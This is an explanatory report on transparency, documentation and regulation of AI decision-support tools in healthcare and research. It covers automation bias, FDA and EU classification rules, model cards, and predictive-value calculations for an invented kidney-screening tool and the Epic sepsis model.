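# Transparency and safeguards for AI tools that make or inform decisions about patients and research participants

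## What these tools do and why safeguards are needed

Hospitals, clinics and research teams use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate what may be wrong with a person, to suggest a test or treatment, and to find people who could join a study. Most of this software is AI decision support, which uses statistical or machine-learned models to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation about a particular person for a professional to consider. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, a UK white paper on how such tools affect clinicians, trace the idea to the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, which applied "if-then" rules drawn from human expertise. Machine-learned models instead learn patterns from data, without anyone writing them down as rules. Someone with enough time could check an expert system rule by rule, but few trained models allow that, which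 is one reason why testing, documenting and explaining them takes so much work.

Physicians have taken up AI quickly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the 1,342 US physicians who answered the question said they used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The headline figure of 81% in the association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), includes another 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered, so 72% is the right figure to compare with 2023. All of these figures are self-reported. The association also expanded its list of applications from 15 to 17 in 2026, which may account for a little of the rise.

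Much of this use does not directly affect decisions about patients. The most common application was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%. Assistive diagnosis was at 17%, up from 12% in 2024. Training has lagged behind, and 27% of respondents had received no AI training from any source.

### Informing, recommending and deciding

The harm that a wrong output can do depends heavily on the role people give the tool.

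A tool that supplies information leaves the user to decide what to do next. In a clinic, it might show a patient's estimated risk of stroke as a number, without advice. In a study, it might gather each participant's laboratory results for the investigator who watches for side effects.

Other tools recommend an action. Lawton and colleagues asked clinicians to decide, in mock consultations with actors as patients, whether to move a person with diabetes to insulin. In one version, a simulated AI tool recommended a treatment, and the clinician chose whether to follow it after talking with the patient. Lawton and colleagues describe this as the most common model of decision support. Researchers can use a tool in the same way to recruit for a trial. The software searches medical records and proposes people who seem to meet the entry criteria, and a research nurse checks each name before inviting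 anyone.

An autonomous tool makes decisions that take effect without a clinician first reviewing the case. One example is a phone application that listens for interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper. In a trial, a model could similarly assign each new participant to a treatment group without an investigator reviewing the assignment, shifting the odds towards whichever treatment is doing better.

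The sleep application comes from *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), a framework by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. It distinguishes software that informs clinical management, software that drives it, and software that treats or diagnoses. The last type is similar to an autonomous tool but broader, because it includes software whose output someone will act on immediately or soon, even if that person is a doctor. IMDRF also rates the patient's situation as critical, serious or non-serious, and combines the two scales into four categories of impact, with IV the highest. Software that informs care in a critical situation is in category II, as is software that drives care in a serious one. This is partly because users have less time in an emergency to reflect on an output and notice that it is wrong.

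In practice, these roles overlap. A risk score becomes a recommendation when a hospital tells its staff to order a test for everyone who scores above a certain number, and a recommendation that nobody has time to question is effectively a decision. "Clinician review" should therefore mean that a licensed professional examines the output before it affects a person, and has the power, time and information to reject it.

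### An invented example: the kidney tool

The following chapters return to one invented example. A hospital installs a tool that reads each adult patient's medical record and estimates the chance that the patient has undiagnosed kidney disease. When the estimate passes a set level, the tool recommends a confirmatory test to the doctor. Early kidney disease often causes no symptoms, so without the tool neither patient nor doctor may have a reason to look for it. The tool only identifies patients who may need the confirmatory test, which establishes whether they have the disease.

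Every such product has an intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patient population for which its maker offers it. The kidney tool's intended use might be to help general practitioners find undiagnosed kidney disease in adults. A hospital that uses it on children or intensive care patients is going outside the intended use, and the maker's test results may no longer hold.

The kidney tool can fill any of the roles. It informs if it shows the doctor only a percentage, it recommends if it also advises testing, and it is autonomous if the hospital connects it to the ordering system so that it books the test itself. The closest real case among IMDRF's examples is software that combines several test results by standard rules to recommend a diagnosis, with kidney function as one of its uses. IMDRF puts that software in category II.

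### How often the tool is right

The kidney tool can wrongly flag a healthy person or miss a sick one, and a single accuracy figure does not show which error is more common. Three measures distinguish between the two errors.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Raising one usually lowers the other. If the hospital lowers the threshold for recommending a test, the tool will catch more people who are ill but will also send more healthy people for a test they did not need.

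A doctor who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is that the patient has the disease. Positive predictive value answers this for flagged patients as a group, by giving the share of them who have the disease. It depends on how common the disease is among the people on whom the hospital uses the tool. In a clinic for older patients with diabetes, a good share of the flags may be right. Among healthy young adults, the same tool with the same sensitivity and specificity may produce mostly false alarms, because few of them are sick and many healthy people can be flagged by mistake. A hospital that has only the maker's sensitivity and specificity therefore cannot tell its doctors how seriously to take a flag until it has some idea of how common the disease is among its own patients.

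False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. When a false alarm leads to a confirmatory test, the result comes back normal and the doctor learns that the tool was wrong. Nobody orders that test after a miss, so the mistake can stay hidden until the patient falls ill.

### Automation bias

Lawton and colleagues note that NHS England, regulatory agencies and the World Health Organization all endorse decision support over systems that replace the clinician. The clinician is supposed to catch the tool's errors. This safeguard depends on how people respond to automated suggestions, and the evidence on that is worrying.

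Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no flag. Suppose that someone files another person's blood result in a patient's record, and the kidney tool recommends a test because of it. The doctor would see that the result made no sense if she looked at the record, but she trusts the flag and orders the test. That is an error of commission. In an error of omission, a patient mentions swollen ankles and foamy urine, both possible signs of kidney trouble, but no flag appears. The doctor doesn't order a test, though she would have done so before the hospital bought the tool. Errors of omission become more likely when a tool has low sensitivity, and false alarms make errors of commission more likely.

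The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers had observed automation bias with older automated systems in settings such as aviation, and that evidence of it now extends to AI-assisted medical diagnosis. People may overlook cues that something is wrong, or they may regard the machine as a better judge than themselves. In one randomised experiment on a data-annotation task, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took more work. According to the report, the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Hospitals can change at least the interface and the accountability.

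The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has also raised this concern. Enzyme, a software vendor, reports that the FDA named errors of commission and omission in its 2022 guidance on decision support. The agency thought automation bias was more likely when software offers a single answer than when it offers a list of options. By that reasoning, the kidney tool's design is riskier because it gives only one recommendation. The FDA has since replaced that guidance, but CITI Program, which provides training in research ethics, notes that the 2026 version still warns of automation bias, especially in urgent settings.

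Doctors should not simply trust these tools less. A clinician who acts against a tool's output overrides it, and overriding a correct flag leaves a sick patient without a test. Lawton and colleagues call the "off" switch the greatest threat to the use of AI in healthcare, because clinicians who find a tool burdensome will stop engaging with it. A safeguard has to improve clinicians' ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones, which depends on what they know.

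### Transparency, and for whom

FDA developed the principles in *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* jointly with the Canadian and British regulators. *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, an announcement from FDA's device centre, describes effective transparency as getting information that could affect risks and patient outcomes to everyone who may interact with a device, including health care providers, patients, and those who pay for care. These groups need different information. A purchasing committee wants to know how the kidney tool performed in testing, the doctor wants to know why it flagged her patient, and the patient may want to know that software was involved.

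Transparency about the tool as a whole comes from tool documentation, a written account of its intended use, inputs, training data, test results and known limits. A short standard version is called a model card. The documentation is mainly for the people who choose, approve and oversee the tool, though clinicians need the essentials before they use it. Documentation for the kidney tool might show that the maker tested it on very few patients under 40.

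An explanation is information about why the tool produced a particular result for a particular person, such as the inputs that counted most or the sources it cited. It helps the clinician at the moment of decision. The kidney tool might explain its flag by listing a rising blood level of creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys clear) and ten years of high blood pressure. The doctor can check both against the record, and would have a chance of spotting the misfiled blood result. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that some decision support falls outside device regulation under US law. One condition is that the software should enable the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

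Disclosure means telling the person affected that AI is involved and what part it plays. The patient or research participant can then ask questions, object where there is a choice, or mention something missing from the record. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it, clear liability rules ranked first on average. Further requirements to disclose AI use to patients ranked last, just behind further requirements for patient consent. These rankings reflect what would persuade physicians, so they do not show what patients want or are owed.

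Explanations, documentation and disclosure to patients cannot replace one another. A plausible explanation of one flag does not show how often flags are wrong, and only the documentation can provide that information. Good documentation will not help a doctor find the misfiled blood result. A hospital may also give its doctors both explanations and documentation without telling patients that the tool exists.

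### Treatment and research

Whether a tool is used in treatment or research also affects what people must be told about it and who must approve its use beforehand. Treatment is meant to help the patient, so the doctor picks the test or drug that seems best for that person and changes course if it does not help. Research seeks knowledge that will mostly benefit other people later. It may involve extra blood samples, a randomly assigned treatment, or a fixed plan that leaves the doctor less freedom to adapt.

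Research carries protections that ordinary care does not, because the researcher's goal can differ from the person's interest. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve research on people before it starts. Informed consent, a person's voluntary agreement after hearing what matters to the choice, is part of treatment too, but in research people are generally told more. Researchers explain the study's purpose, what is experimental about it, and the freedom to refuse or leave, though the rules on consent allow exceptions.

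The same software can be used for treatment or for research. A doctor who uses the kidney tool to decide whether her patient needs a test is treating that patient. If the hospital turns the tool on in a randomly chosen half of its clinics and compares how many cases each half finds to learn whether the tool works, it is doing research, even though every appointment looks like ordinary care. The patients are then research participants, meaning people whom researchers study through interaction, intervention or identifiable data. By that definition, a team that runs the tool on old records with names attached also has research participants, although it never meets them.

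Errors also have different consequences in research. If a team uses the kidney tool to find candidates for a drug trial, a false positive may bring a healthy person in for a screening visit that does nothing for their own care, while a missed case keeps someone out of the trial. If the tool misses one group more often than others, such as younger patients, the trial will enrol too few of them, and doctors will know less about how the drug works in people of that age.

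## Establishing which rules apply to a tool

The kidney tool's legal status determines who checks it before a hospital uses it. If the law treats it as a medical device, its maker may first have to satisfy a regulator or an independent assessor. Otherwise the hospital may be the first outside party to look at the maker's evidence. Whether a tool counts as a device depends mostly on four facts: who uses the output, what data go into the tool, how soon someone must act, and whether the output directs the user's judgement or supports it. All four matter under American law, while European law classifies software mainly by its purpose and how risky that purpose is. The same product can therefore escape device regulation in the United States but need a certificate in the European Union. Both systems start from the intended use, so the maker's statement of that use is the first thing to read.

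### The four American criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of the US definition of a medical device. Software leaves the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
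3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it.

FDA published a new interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. FDA still listed it as final in September. As guidance, it describes how the agency intends to apply the law and creates no binding duties of its own.

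The first question is who will use the tool, because the answer is usually simple. FDA defines a professional as anyone whom a state or similar authority has licensed, registered or certified to provide care, including nurses, pharmacists and technologists. A research coordinator without such a credential would not count. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers is a device. Under older policies, FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk patient software, but the law firm Covington notes that the 2026 guidance added no new policy for symptom checkers or health chatbots.

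Whether software is a device depends partly on the kind of data it analyses. Software that analyses a pattern remains a device. A single blood glucose result is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, though FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. Blood pressure readings from separate clinic visits do not normally make a pattern, but hourly heart rate and oxygen readings do. Software that analyses an image, for example to measure a nodule on a scan, is also a device, whereas software that works from the radiologist's written report may not be.

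Urgency affects whether a tool meets the fourth criterion because, in FDA's view, a professional who must act at once is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device even if it uses only ordinary data from the medical record.

The remaining distinction is between supporting a professional's judgement and directing it. A list of treatment options, ranked or unranked, counts as support. FDA considers that a specific diagnosis or a single instruction steers the decision, so it does not meet the third criterion.

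### When there is only one sensible option

In 2022 FDA applied that last distinction strictly, treating software as a device if it gave one answer instead of a list, or if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. According to Covington, this was a practical problem because developers seemed to need a list of options even when only one made clinical sense.

Since January 2026 FDA has used enforcement discretion for software that offers a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets all the other criteria. This means that FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements, although they apply. FDA's examples include a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and another that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions.

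Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) stress in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that this software still fails the third criterion. FDA has chosen not to regulate it and can reverse that decision without action by Congress. Covington adds that the agency does not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is "clinically appropriate".

Opinions differ on how far FDA has loosened its rules. Its commissioner presented the guidance as a cut in unnecessary regulation. Covington sees no fundamental change, since most of the 2022 policy remains. Gonzalez and Newberger, who also advise device companies, ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. Their concern is reasonable, because the single-answer tools that FDA linked to automation bias in 2022 now reach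 clinicians more easily. The guidance also mentions AI only in passing, as one technique a maker might have used, and Covington notes that FDA has not yet addressed products such as medical chatbots for clinicians.

### The kidney tool under American law

As the hospital bought it, the kidney tool reads laboratory results, blood pressures and diagnoses from the record, all of which count as medical information. A rising creatinine level needs care because it is a series of measurements, and FDA treats readings of troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) taken over 24 hours as a pattern. But FDA accepts software that interprets the daily results of a routine blood panel, which includes creatinine. Creatinine results from clinic visits months apart should not count as a pattern.

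The user is a doctor who has days or weeks to decide on a confirmatory test, but the tool's output is a problem because it gives an estimate for one disease and a single recommendation. On a strict reading, the tool probably fails the third criterion, so its maker depends on enforcement discretion. FDA's cardiovascular example is similar, but that tool predicts future events, while the kidney tool estimates whether a disease is already present. The maker would also have to argue that the confirmatory test is the only appropriate next step. A version that listed several options, such as a repeat blood test, a urine test or a referral, would have a stronger case for meeting the criterion outright.

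Either version must also satisfy the fourth criterion, for which FDA recommends that makers disclose the tool's purpose, inputs and testing, and the reasons for its output for each patient. Failing this criterion alone can make a tool a device. In one of FDA's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device only because the professional gets too little information about how it works.

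Small changes to the product can reverse its classification. If the maker adds a kidney ultrasound scan as an input, the tool becomes a device, however well its output is explained, because it now analyses a medical image. Enforcement discretion would not apply, since it covers only software that meets the other criteria. If the maker used the radiologist's written report instead of the scan, the original classification would not change.

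If the tool doesn't use the scan but predicts kidney failure within the next 24 hours, the data and the user are the same as before, but the doctor has to act immediately. In FDA's parallel example, a cardiovascular tool that makes a prediction for the next 24 hours is a device and remains under the agency's oversight. Gonzalez and Newberger found no clear point at which a prediction becomes distant enough for FDA to forgo oversight. FDA is willing to do so for a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. It regards a tool that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, but gives no time frame for the prediction. A maker whose tool predicts a week or two ahead would do well to ask the agency.

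Finally, suppose that the original tool sends its recommendation to the patient's phone. It is now a device because the reader is not a professional, even though the model, data and wording are the same. A version that booked the test itself would also be a device, because it would replace the doctor's judgement.

Medical devices must meet FDA requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale. A tool that falls outside the definition of a device, or is under enforcement discretion, may reach a hospital without this review. The purchasing committee should therefore ask the maker which of these categories it claims for the tool and why, and should not accept "FDA compliant" as an answer.

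### How a tool becomes high-risk in Europe

The European Union regulates medical devices through the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and a companion regulation for laboratory and other in vitro tests (IVDR). Its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, can also apply to these devices. Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to AI that it classes as high-risk. A medical tool can be classed as high-risk because of its status under device law or because its use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses.

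The law firm Taylor Wessing sets out the conditions for the device-law route under the Act's Annex I. The AI must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device must need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU law before they go on sale. Devices in Class I, the lowest risk class, often don't need this assessment because their makers certify them.

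Most decision support cannot use that exception. As AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* explains, device law currently puts software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in Class IIa at least. The kidney tool supplies such information, so it needs assessment by a notified body and counts as high-risk. Supporting a professional's decision therefore brings a tool under device law in Europe, although it helps a tool qualify for exemption in the United States. Adding the scan, the 24-hour prediction or the message to the patient, which mattered so much to FDA, might raise the tool's device class in Europe, but the tool would be high-risk either way.

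Software that drafts clinical notes is harder to classify. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) describes wide variation in how people have done so. Some have argued that a tool which only drafts an entry for the doctor to confirm is not a medical device, but opinion seems to be moving towards treating such tools as devices that need a notified body. The classification depends heavily on what the clinic does with the notes.

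The other route is Annex III, which lists uses that can make a system high-risk regardless of device law, including the triage of emergency patients. If an emergency department used the kidney tool's score to decide whom to see first, the hospital would have to consider this route too, and it would also be departing from the tool's intended use. The Act separately exempts AI built solely for scientific research.

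### The 2026 amendment and its dates

These high-risk duties do not yet apply because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Systems that are high-risk through Annex III must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those that are high-risk through Annex I, including medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. For a triage tool that is also a medical device, 2 December 2027 is the safer date to plan for, since the amendment makes no exception for products that fall under both annexes.

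In the recitals to the amendment, the European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing products, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, finds the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly give the EU more time. She objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, a problem that a delay does not solve.

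A system already on the market when the AI Act's high-risk duties begin will have to meet them only if its design changes significantly after that date. A hospital could therefore buy the kidney tool in early 2028 and use the same design for years without the Act's high-risk protections, though device law would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030, so state-run hospitals need to find out whether they count as public authorities for this purpose.

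Makers and hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whatever the tool's risk class. Those measures should fit the staff's training and the people on whom they use the system. The amendment makes clear that no employer has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

It also narrowed the term "safety component". An AI feature inside a device no longer qualifies if it serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger someone. A scanner's appointment-scheduling feature might no longer qualify, but a feature that limits the radiation dose still would. The change does not exempt the kidney tool, because the tool is itself the device.

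### Two sets of rules for one product

From August 2028 the kidney tool's maker will have to comply with both device law and the AI Act. According to Taylor Wessing, the Act requires risk management, control of training data, technical documentation, transparency, logging, cybersecurity, monitoring after sale, and human oversight (Article 14). Device law already partly covers these requirements.

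The amendment reduces the duplication in two ways. Makers will follow the assessment procedure in device law, and the notified body will check the AI Act's requirements as part of it. The European Commission can also limit particular AI Act duties where device law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. The limits must leave the Act's overall level of protection intact. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify them in delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers in the main law. Parliament or the Council of member states can block these acts. Until the Commission specifies the limits, makers should plan for both sets of duties in full. Mondaq points them to MDCG 2025-6, a Q&A document on how the laws apply together, endorsed by the EU's device and AI coordination bodies.

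### The proposed device-law reform

A second reform could change this arrangement before it takes effect. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 16 December 2025, would revise both device regulations and amend Annex I of the AI Act. Anyone can follow its progress under procedure number 2025/0404(COD) (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

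Annex I of the AI Act has two sections, and the dispute is about which of them should contain medical devices. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, which currently includes medical devices. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B, and most requirements have to come from the law on the product itself. The amendment of July 2026 moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Parliament had wanted the same for medical devices and, according to Medical Device Network, voted for it by a large majority on 26 March. The Council preferred to keep devices subject to both the Act's high-risk duties and device law. MedTech Europe, the industry's association, reports that the Council's position prevailed. The association has since turned its attention to the reform of device law.

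The reform would also change which software needs assessment by a notified body. AboutPharma says the proposal grades software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and by how much the output influences their care, much as IMDRF does. Software that informs or drives care in non-serious situations would fall into Class I, and its maker could declare conformity without a notified body. Such a tool would also no longer meet the AI Act's test for high-risk devices, even if devices stayed in Section A. Parliament's draft report of summer 2026 proposed further changes to these rules, but Arnold & Porter does not expect them to widen Class I much (*Virtual And Digital Health Digest*, 2026). The kidney tool would probably remain above Class I if regulators regard undiagnosed kidney disease as serious.

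Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. The Romanian news site Calea Europeană reports in *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* that the committee wants to remove requirements duplicated in the AI Act and the MDR, and to have the Commission propose rules for AI devices through delegated acts. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. These proposals are not yet law because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text.

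Critics think patients would lose protection. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) criticised the same move when Parliament proposed it for the July amendment. It argued that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the meaningful duties that go with it, and that copying requirements into device law would not make up for the loss. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, repeated the warning in September in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), although its members have a commercial interest in testing.

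The industry answers that the duties would move rather than disappear. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that the specialised notified bodies that already assess devices should handle the AI requirements in the same assessment. It concedes that there was a real risk of simplification stripping out AI-specific duties. Calea Europeană's *Comisarul european pentru sănătate* reports that the health commissioner, Oliver Várhelyi, made a similar case in October, saying that putting all the AI rules into device law would make them clearer and more coherent.

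The critics are right that most of the AI Act's direct duties would immediately stop applying to devices moved to Section B. Whatever replaced them would depend on rules that the Commission has yet to write. The industry has a fair point about duplication, but the July amendment already provides for a single assessment and allows the Commission to remove overlapping duties, provided that overall protection does not fall. The reform would be easier to defend if it carried the same condition and if devices stayed in Section A until the new rules were ready. Otherwise, even a supporter of the move quoted by Medical Device Network expects a "disorderly transition". For now, makers and hospitals should plan for the law as it stands.

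| Tool and use | Classification | Resulting duties |
|---|---|---|
| **US:** list of options for a professional, based on record data, not urgent | Not a device if the professional can review the basis | No FDA review before sale |
| **US:** the kidney tool's single recommendation to a doctor | Probably a device under enforcement discretion | FDA does not enforce device requirements, but may change its policy |
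| **US:** tool that analyses a scan or predicts an event within 24 hours | Device | Device requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale |
| **US:** recommendation to a patient | Device | As above, unless another FDA policy leaves it alone |
| **EU:** decision support in Class IIa or higher, such as the kidney tool | High-risk through Annex I | Notified-body assessment now; AI Act high-risk duties from 2 August 2028 |
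| **EU:** self-certified Class I software | Not high-risk through Annex I | Device law, with the maker's own declaration; support for staff's understanding of AI |
| **EU:** triage of emergency patients | High-risk through Annex III | AI Act high-risk duties from 2 December 2027; device law too if the tool is a device |

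## Documenting the tool's purpose, evidence and limits

A hospital can check the evidence for the kidney tool only if the maker discloses it. In the United States, the most useful template for disclosure is the list that FDA attaches to its fourth criterion, which requires that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation. FDA recommends the items on the list but doesn't require them, so a maker can meet the criterion in another way. But FDA drew on its experience with both regulated devices and exempt software, so a buyer can reasonably ask any maker for the same information.

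### What a clinician needs to know

The list begins with the tool's purpose, intended users and intended patients. For example, a tool built to find long-standing kidney disease in general practice may give a misleading score in intensive care, where acute illness can raise creatinine within a day or two. The score looks the same in both settings, so the doctor has to know where the tool can be relied on.

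FDA also wants makers to identify the data the tool requires and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they matter and how good they have to be. The wrong unit, for example, can ruin a result. American laboratories usually report creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and European ones in micromoles per litre, which gives a number about 88 times larger for the same blood sample. A tool that expects the first unit and receives the second could flag nearly everyone.

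The description of how the maker built the model can be short. FDA asks for the general approach, such as statistical modelling or expert panel judgement, in as much detail as suits the user. A clinician most needs to know what the maker trained the model to predict. The California Department of Justice (2026), in a letter to the federal government, recounts a failure that Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019. Hospitals and insurers picked patients for extra care with an algorithm that used past healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. The kidney tool could have a similar flaw. If its maker used recorded diagnoses as the outcome, the model may rate people whom doctors rarely test as healthy.

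A clinician also needs to know whose records the model was trained on. FDA suggests describing the collection sites and the patients' sex, ethnicity and diseases, so that clinicians can judge whether those patients resemble their own. The maker should say whether it kept the validation data separate from the development data, because a model usually performs better on records it was trained on than on new ones.

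Overall results can hide poor performance in a subgroup. Suppose the maker tested the kidney tool on 1,000 people with kidney disease, 900 of them aged 40 or over. If the tool flagged 792 of the older patients and 58 of the 100 younger ones, its overall sensitivity would be 85%, but it would have missed 42% of the younger group. The documentation should therefore give results for each important group, along with the number of patients tested, because results from small groups are imprecise. If the maker had tested only 20 younger patients with the disease and the tool had flagged 17, its measured sensitivity in that group would also be 85%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

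Makers should list any patient groups missing from the tests separately from known weaknesses, because a clinician will react differently to "never tested in pregnancy" than to "performs poorly in pregnancy". The FDA asks for enough detail about the validation studies to show in which groups performance is untested or highly variable.

Medical records often lack data, and a model can handle the gaps in several ways. If a patient has no recent creatinine result, the kidney tool might give no estimate, or it might use the average value for people of the same age. Using the average makes the patient look healthier than anyone knows her to be. FDA recommends that the output alert the user to missing, corrupted or unexpected values. The documentation should also explain what the tool does with such values.

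Finally, the hospital needs the software's version number and the date and nature of the last change. FDA mentions dates or versions for the sources behind a recommendation, such as clinical guidelines, but its list does not include the software's own version. A buyer should add this, because a new threshold or a retrained model can make the old test results irrelevant. A doctor who learned last year that most flags were false may also need to be told if that is no longer true.

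FDA expects this background whether or not the software is proprietary, so a maker cannot cite trade secrets to refuse a request for it. The agency warns against overloading users and suggests putting the information that matters most to the decision first, with further detail available. For the kidney tool, that could mean a few sentences beside the flag, a two-page model card for the department and a full technical file for the purchasing committee.

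### The European list and the voluntary model card

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires much of the same information in the instructions for use that accompany a high-risk system. These must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger people. They must also describe performance for particular groups and requirements for input data "where appropriate", which leaves makers some room to argue that they can omit these details. Article 13 goes further than FDA on what happens after purchase, requiring information on human oversight, maintenance, software updates, and any changes the maker had planned at the time of the initial assessment. Where relevant, the maker must also explain how the hospital can collect and read the system's logs.

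These duties will apply to medical device makers from 2 August 2028. Article 13 is written for "deployers", the organisations that use a system, whereas FDA's list covers what the individual professional can understand. A European hospital will still have to turn the instructions into something its doctors can read.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, publishes a voluntary model card that people often compare to a nutrition label. It has fields for the version, intended users and patients, uses to avoid, known risks and biases, the type of model, the data behind it, and results on usefulness, fairness and safety. The common layout helps purchasing committees compare products, which is hard to do using instructions in different formats. But the maker fills in the card, so a complete one can still contain weak evidence.

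### From accuracy figures to a limitation statement

Suppose the kidney tool has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, and a hospital runs it on 10,000 patients. Its positive predictive value then depends on prevalence, the share of those patients who have undiagnosed kidney disease.

At a prevalence of 10%, 1,000 of the 10,000 patients have the disease. The tool flags 850 of them and misses 150. It also flags 10% of the 9,000 patients without the disease, which adds 900 false alarms. Of the 1,750 flags, 850 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 48.6%.

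At a prevalence of 1%, only 100 patients have the disease. The tool flags 85 of them and misses 15, but it also wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy patients. Only 85 of the 1,075 flags (7.9%) are correct.

| In 10,000 patients | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 850 | 85 |
| Missed cases | 150 | 15 |
| False alarms | 900 | 990 |
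| Positive predictive value | 48.6% | 7.9% |
| Confirmatory tests for each case found | about 2 | about 13 |

The general formula, with each quantity written as a fraction, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The second term in the brackets represents false alarms, and it dominates when a disease is rare. To make flags as reliable at 1% prevalence as at 10%, the maker would have to raise specificity from 90% to about 99.1% without losing sensitivity. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across groups. They may not, since a tool often finds advanced disease more easily than early disease, and a specialist clinic sees more patients with advanced disease.

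A maker that advertises "85% sensitivity and 90% specificity" tells the truth in both settings, yet a doctor who reads those figures might think that nine flags in ten are correct. The limitation statement should correct that mistake in words she can use during an appointment:

> This tool screens adults in general practice for undiagnosed kidney disease. A flag means the patient may need a confirmatory test; it is not a diagnosis. In a clinic where 1 patient in 10 has undiagnosed kidney disease, about half of flags are correct. Where 1 in 100 has it, about 1 flag in 13 is correct. The tool misses about 15 of every 100 people who have the disease, so any patient whose symptoms or history concern you still needs a test, even without a flag. The maker tested very few patients under 40, so the tool's accuracy in that group is uncertain.

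The hospital should replace the two general figures with its own as soon as it can. If doctors order the confirmatory test for every flagged patient, the share of positive results is the local predictive value, so the hospital doesn't have to measure prevalence first. A few hundred flags will give a usable estimate. To measure how many cases the tool misses, the hospital would also have to test a sample of patients without flags, which costs more and may count as research.

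### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, is the best-known American example of a tool whose performance in a hospital differed from its maker's figures. The model was meant to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had it, though little independent evidence on its accuracy was public.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. At the alert threshold tested, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight patients for each real case.

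Wong and colleagues also measured how well the model ranked patients, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They found 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, so the model separated sick patients from others less well than Epic had claimed. Low prevalence can explain a low predictive value, as it does for the kidney tool, but not a difference in this score.

The study covered a single health system and an early version of the model, so its figures do not apply to every hospital or to the product on sale today. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in October 2022 that Epic had revised the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and was now advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. A hospital that used the revised model but still relied on the old documentation would have had the wrong figures.

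### What audits of device summaries have found

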